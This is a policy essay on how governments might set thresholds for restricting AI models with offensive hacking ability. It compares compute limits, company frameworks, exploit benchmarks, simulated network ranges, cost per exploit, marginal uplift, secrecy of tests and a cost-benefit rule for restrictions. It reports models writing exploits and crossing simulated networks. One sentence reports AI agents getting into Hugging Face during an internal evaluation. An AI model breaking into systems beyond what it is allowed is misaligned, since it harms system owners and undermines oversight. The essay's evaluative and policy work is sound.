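Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a convenient threshold because developers know the figure in advance and don't have to run a hacking test. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's proposed rules would start at 10²⁵ operations and also take company size into account.

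Hacking ability depends on much more than compute. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without building a new base model. Semgrep tripled GPT-5.5's score on one kind of web flaw by changing only the software around the model.

Compute is still useful for deciding which developers must have their models properly tested for cyber capability. Developers far below the compute threshold could skip the expense, as long as officials accept that they will occasionally miss a small model trained specifically for hacking.

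### Describing the ability in words

Executive Order 14110 also defined a "dual-use foundation model" by what it could do. The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. One example was enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against a wide range of targets. Models with safeguards still counted. The order required developers to report to the government, including on their safety tests, but didn't stop them from releasing anything.

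This wording describes the right capability, and Mythos Preview would clearly have met it. Opus 4.6 is harder to classify because it found many flaws in Firefox but wrote only two exploits in several hundred attempts. The order used the compute figure as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could write more precise criteria.

AI companies have written their own thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two for hacking. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it can write working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

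The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, according to Socket. OpenAI released it, so it presumably thinks it now has those safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models are Critical too. The public gets versions with tighter safeguards, while approved security professionals can apply for a more permissive version, which OpenAI still monitors.

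Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. Google then has to protect the model's weights more tightly and write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold. It listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, possibly with tiered access. Cheng and colleagues explain that when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model. The company instead tested the model by having it look for new zero-days and seeing what it did with them.

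All these definitions require somebody to decide what "hardened" or "severe" means, and a company that wants to sell a model has an interest in the answer. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving its own products the highest rating. The rating has changed who gets which version, but it has not kept the models off the market.

### ExploitBench and its ladder

Benchmark scores look more objective. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to show how far a model gets before it fails. Each flaw has 16 milestones, grouped into five tiers that resemble the stages of a human expert's work. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model reached at least one milestone on in each tier. These are the May results, without hints, and count the best of three runs.

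| Tier | Milestones | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| Control memory inside the engine's barrier | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Control memory outside the barrier | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Take over the program | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5's single entry in the last row means it redirected the program once but did not then run its own code. Only Mythos Preview ran its own code in this version of the test.

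Lee and Brumley also made the test hard to cheat on. To prove that it can read memory, for example, a model has to return a random number that the grading program has just hidden there.

The engine's barrier seems a fairly natural place on the ladder for a threshold. In May, eight of the nine models almost never got past it, while Mythos Preview did so on about half the flaws.

An average score would hide this. A model that reached all nine milestones in the first three tiers on every flaw, but never got past the barrier, would score 9/16, or 56%. CAISI gave Mythos Preview almost the same score, 57.2%, although the model wrote full exploits for nearly half the flaws. A rule based on ExploitBench should therefore count completed exploits, or at least escapes from the barrier, instead of using the average.

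### ExploitGym and the choice of what to count

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software, with 520 flaws from ordinary programs, 185 from Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 from the Linux kernel. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an exploit that retrieves a secret "flag". Unlike ExploitBench, ExploitGym doesn't give the model the patch by default.

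Strong models often retrieve the flag by exploiting a different flaw from the one they were given. Wang and colleagues don't count those cases as successes, because they want to compare models on the same flaws. They also reran the successful tasks with standard protections switched on.

| Model | Flag by any route | Flag through the intended flaw | Intended flaw, protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
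| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is 8% in the first column, 31% in the second and more than 100% in the third. An official could cite the first column to justify treating the two models alike, or the third to justify restricting only Mythos Preview. The first column is relevant to risk because an attacker can use any flaw that works, but real targets have their protections on. The best measure would count successful attacks on protected machines, whichever flaw they use.

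The kind of software matters too. On the core of Linux, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 22 exploits to 12.

Safeguards make the biggest difference. OpenAI and Anthropic switched off their filters for these tests. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit, and in 88% of cases the filter stopped it before it had used any tools. However, Wang and colleagues used their ordinary instructions and did not try to disguise the request. A threshold needs scores both with and without filters. The unfiltered score shows what someone could do with a stolen model or after bypassing the filters. The filtered score should be measured after a serious attempt to get around the filters, so that it shows what the public can do.

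### Scores that depend on the tester

Lee and Brumley tried nudging the models when they stopped early or went 50 turns without submitting anything. With nudges, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 controlled memory inside the barrier rose from 13 to 22. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. Mythos Preview wrote 18 full exploits without nudges and 16 with them, covering 21 different flaws in total by Cheng and colleagues' count. GPT-5.5 wrote its only full exploit when run in OpenAI's own coding tool, which also cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10.

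The time limit also affects the result. Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per task. When they extended this to six, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing because it had stopped improving after half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after the second hour. A short test therefore underestimates strong models more than weak ones, and strong models are the ones a safety test most needs to measure accurately.

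Lee and Brumley limit the number of turns rather than the time, because a time limit penalises a model whose provider has slow servers. This makes comparisons fairer, but a criminal can keep going until he runs out of money or patience. A government would do better to test at several budgets and check whether the score is still rising at the largest one. If it is, that score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

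Models can also score badly because they refuse or give up. GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds. Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, fewer than its predecessor, because it often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train that reluctance away, so testers should try to do the same before they trust a low score.

Small differences near a threshold mean little. AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a later comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. Mythos Preview would have exceeded a 70% threshold on the earlier figure but not on the later one, while GPT-5.5 would have exceeded it.

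### When everybody gets full marks

Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May, and GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it by the autumn. Epoch AI also considers two older, widely used hacking benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, essentially exhausted. A benchmark can be exhausted below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty or impossible.

A model with full marks on ExploitBench is still dangerous in the way the test measures, but the test cannot show whether it is more dangerous than another model with full marks. A decision about the next model requires that comparison. An old benchmark can therefore remain useful as a minimum threshold, while testers keep building harder ones to detect the next jump in capability.

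### Attacks on simulated networks

Benchmarks like these give the model a flaw and don't test the rest of an attack. Britain's AI Security Institute tests longer attacks on its "ranges", or simulated networks. One of them, a company network called The Last Ones, contains a 32-step attack route planted by its designers. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts at first and six of ten in later testing, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten.

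The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest network so far, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers followed standard defensive practice and did not deliberately leave a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

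The institute's cyber range results are probably the best public evidence that a model can break into a reasonably secure network by itself. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute says the results support OpenAI's Critical rating.

The test has some serious gaps, which Thesis9 sets out:

- Nobody was defending the network. It had automated security controls but no staff to notice an intruder and respond.
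- A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. That gave the models less to search through, but also fewer ways in.

The lack of defenders probably matters most. In separate tests by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at most kinds of attack but only about as good at avoiding detection, succeeding 52% of the time compared with Sol's 51%. A model that can cross an unguarded network in 15 hours might set off an alarm in the first hour, but an alarm would do little to protect a small hospital where nobody is watching at night.

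A threshold based on one range would also quickly go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and its successor solved it every time, so the range went from too hard to too easy with almost no warning. The institute plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. Testers could also put human defenders in the network and record how long the model goes unnoticed. That would cost more, and the results would be less consistent because some defenders are better than others.

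### New exploits on real software

The most realistic test is to point a model at current products and see whether it can break them. Irregular do this with FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found an unknown flaw in a widely used database and wrote an exploit that ran its own code on the server. An attacker who could reach the server over a network could have used the exploit to read the data.

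Memorised answers are little help in breaking a product through a flaw that nobody has found, and success at this is close to what people fear. Failure is harder to interpret, because the tester can't tell whether the model was too weak or the product had no suitable flaw.

Testers also have to guess how hard each challenge is. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges Irregular had labelled hard and 30% of the medium ones, so the labels are imperfect. Testers report each new flaw to the vendor, which fixes it, so a test six months later uses different software.

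Irregular write that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets", but OpenAI rates the model Critical, a level it defines by attacks on hardened targets. Both can be right if Zero Energy counts as hardened and Irregular's hardest targets are even better defended. But if the restriction of a product worth billions of dollars depended on the word "hardened", the company's lawyers would contest its meaning at length.

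### Cost per exploit

A threshold could instead be a price, such as $2,000 for a working exploit against well-defended software. Price matters to attackers, and it includes the cost of failed attempts, which a best-of-three score leaves out.

The price alone can be misleading, though. Wang and colleagues give the average cost of an attempt across all 898 tasks, from which one can work out the cost of each success:

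| Model | Average cost per task | Exploits | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $34.55 | 120 | about $260 |
| GPT-5.4 | $25.43 | 54 | about $420 |
| Opus 4.7 | $3.40 | 7 | about $440 |
| Opus 4.6 | $21.76 | 15 | about $1,300 |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly eight times as many exploits as Opus 4.7, but the two look almost equally dangerous when measured by price. Opus 4.7's price was low because it stopped quickly on anything difficult. A price threshold therefore has to specify a target, and perhaps a minimum success rate, or it will flag models that can only write easy exploits.

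Prices also fall across all models, so a threshold kept at $2,000 for several years would come to cover ordinary models that nobody would think of restricting. Developers could even stay above the threshold by charging more, which would not stop someone who stole the weights.

Cheng and colleagues instead measure how much money an attacker could steal. They had models attack copies of smart contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026. Mythos Preview took $35 million in the simulation, $15 million more than the next-best model. Politicians can grasp a dollar figure more easily than a percentage, but the test had only 12 exploits, so one large theft can change the total considerably.

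### Marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond the tools already available. It best fits the purpose of a restriction, because withholding a model achieves nothing if attackers can do the same with another one. It is also the hardest to measure. A direct test would give two similar groups the same hacking task, one with the new model and the other with the best alternative, and compare the results. Novices and experts would need separate tests, since a model may help one far more than the other.

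The measured gain from a new model depends on what testers compare it with. On CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks, Epoch AI lists scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 added about 8 percentage points over Mythos Preview and about 20 over Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy. Opus 4.8 is the better comparison for a decision about public release, because most attackers never had Mythos Preview.

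If officials compare each model only with the one before, ten releases that each add a little capability could all pass, even if the tenth is far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Officials could avoid this by also comparing each model with what attackers had a year earlier.

A test of uplift should measure speed and scale as well as skill. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, although the AI agents' tools gave attackers no new capability and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers often used cheap open models. A test that looked only for new capabilities would have found no uplift, even though organisations in several sectors were reporting more incidents.

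A sensible threshold would probably use several of these measures in turn. Developers above a compute limit would have to take the tests. These would measure how well a model can exploit protected software and attack fresh networks. Its marginal uplift would then indicate whether restricting it would achieve anything.

### Whether the threshold should be secret

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA sets a classified threshold. The text in the Federal Register allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't require them to.

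Mingyan Liu's essay *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026) objects that the same official writes the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake.

Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and expert staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, and Liu doesn't ask the government to publish the tests. The order lacks criteria for trusted partners, so NIST would publish some, based on what an organisation does. Liu accepts that another layer of review takes time and money.

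This would be a real improvement, though the assessors, who don't rely on AI companies, do rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably catch technical errors but be slower to say that the threshold was in the wrong place. Liu compares her plan to FedRAMP's certification of cloud services. But FedRAMP publishes its requirements, so a company that fails can see why.

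Zero Energy is a good argument for openness because the AI Security Institute disclosed that it had misconfigured the network, so readers can discount the result. If the NSA made the same mistake in a classified test, a developer might lose months of sales without anyone outside the government learning why.

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it doesn't prevent a test from becoming too easy. Zero Energy was new, but both Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it.

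The government could keep the test questions secret and publish nearly everything else, including the kinds of target, the protections in place, the budget, whether filters are on, how many successes count as passing, and what happens to a model that passes. It could also publish old questions once it replaces them, so that outsiders could check their quality. Developers could then estimate months in advance whether a model was likely to cross the threshold. Foreign intelligence services would learn that the United States worries about exploits for browsers and operating systems, but they surely know that already.

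### A rule for deciding when to restrict

Even a perfect test of hacking ability measures only one side of the decision. Suppose a model has passed the threshold, and officials want to know whether to keep it from the public. A simple rule is to restrict it while

h > (1 − s)d + k

Here h is the extra harm that attackers would do each month if everyone had the model, and d is the harm that defenders with open access would prevent. s is the share of d that would still be prevented if only vetted users had access, so (1 − s)d is the defensive benefit lost. k is all other harm from a restriction, such as lost sales and damaged trust.

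In an invented example, h = 100, d = 120 and k = 10, in millions of dollars a month. A full block leaves defenders with none of the benefit, so s = 0 and the right-hand side is 120 + 10 = 130. That is more than 100, so a full block does more harm than good. If staged access keeps 60% of the benefit, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 120 + 10 = 58, and the restriction has a net benefit of $42 million a month. With these numbers, staged access is worthwhile as long as it keeps more than a quarter of the defensive benefit.

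This is how someone can believe that a model helps defenders more than attackers and still favour restricting it for a while. The choice of partners matters so much because a programme that reaches only a few large companies might have an s of 0.2, and would then fail.

The rule assumes that a restriction prevents all of h. If thieves and dishonest partners still cause 30% of that harm, the restriction prevents 70, which is more than 58. If they cause half of it, the restriction prevents only 50 and isn't worth having.

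Officials should also compare the alternatives with each other. Suppose a public version with good filters keeps 85% of the defensive benefit and prevents 80% of the harm. Subtracting the losses, 0.15 × 120 + 10 = 28, from the 80 in prevented harm leaves a net gain of 52. This is more than the 42 from staged access, so a restriction can pass the rule and still be worse than another option.

### Why a restriction needs an end date

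The harm that a restriction prevents, h, shrinks as attackers get substitutes. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind closed ones. If substitutes replace a fifth of the restricted model's original value to attackers each month, h falls from 100 to zero in five months. How much defenders lose from the restriction depends on whether they can use the substitutes too.

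| Month | Harm prevented (h) | Cost if substitutes help only attackers | Cost if they help defenders equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 58 | 58 |
| 1 | 80 | 58 | 48.4 |
| 2 | 60 | 58 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 40 | 58 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20 | 58 | 19.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 58 | 10 |

The restriction stops being worthwhile just after the second month if substitutes help only attackers, and just after the fourth if they help defenders equally. In both cases, it should end before attackers have a complete replacement, so waiting until an open model matches the restricted one on every test would be too long.

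Substitutes may also arrive suddenly. If h stayed at 100 for five months and then dropped to zero, the restriction would be worth keeping for all five months. Repairs reduce h as well, since attackers can't use a flaw that everyone has patched.

Officials don't know any of these quantities well. They could limit each restriction to perhaps three months at the outset, and extend it only if they can show that h is still high. Without an end date, officials risk very little by leaving a restriction in place, but could be blamed for the next big attack if they lift it.

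Uncertainty about h also explains much of the disagreement. Suppose h has an 80% chance of being 20 and a 20% chance of being 420. The average is 100, so staged access passes the rule, even though it will turn out to be a waste four times out of five. People who look back on a few quiet months will conclude that the restriction was a mistake, but they may be wrong because it could have been justified by the risk at the time.

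The rule also assumes that officials can reconsider every month. They can do that with a hosted model but not with open weights, because releasing weights commits everybody to all the harm and benefit that follow. So it makes sense to ask for stronger evidence before an open release.

### Models that never leave the company

A threshold that applies only at release doesn't cover the period before it, when the fewest people know what the model can do. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and someone who steals a model's weights can use it before launch.

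The voluntary framework only partly covers this. It lets developers have unfinished models assessed, but the 30 days of government access never begin if a company does not plan to release the model to trusted partners.

Company policies differ on whether cyber thresholds apply before release. OpenAI's 2025 framework applied its Critical level during development as well as at release. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework called for a safety case before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, but did not extend this to hacking ability.

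A good objection to applying the same restrictions internally is that developers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, to build its filters and to find flaws for others to fix. In terms of the rule, a ban on internal use would give up nearly all of d, including the benefit to vetted partners, to prevent a smaller h. Government approval for every internal experiment would also be slow, and might discourage companies from testing for hacking ability.

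A model that crosses the threshold should face different requirements for internal use. The developer should have to isolate test systems from the internet, monitor the model's agents, protect the weights against theft and tell the government. None of this stops research, and most of it is ordinary security practice. The cost would fall mainly on companies that can afford it, since few others can train such a model.

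Testing would have to start early and continue. According to Epoch AI, the unfinished version of Mythos Preview that some testers used was only about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, so a single early test would have missed the later improvement. Testing just before launch leaves little time to act on the results. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November, and the public learned about Zero Energy on 1 December.
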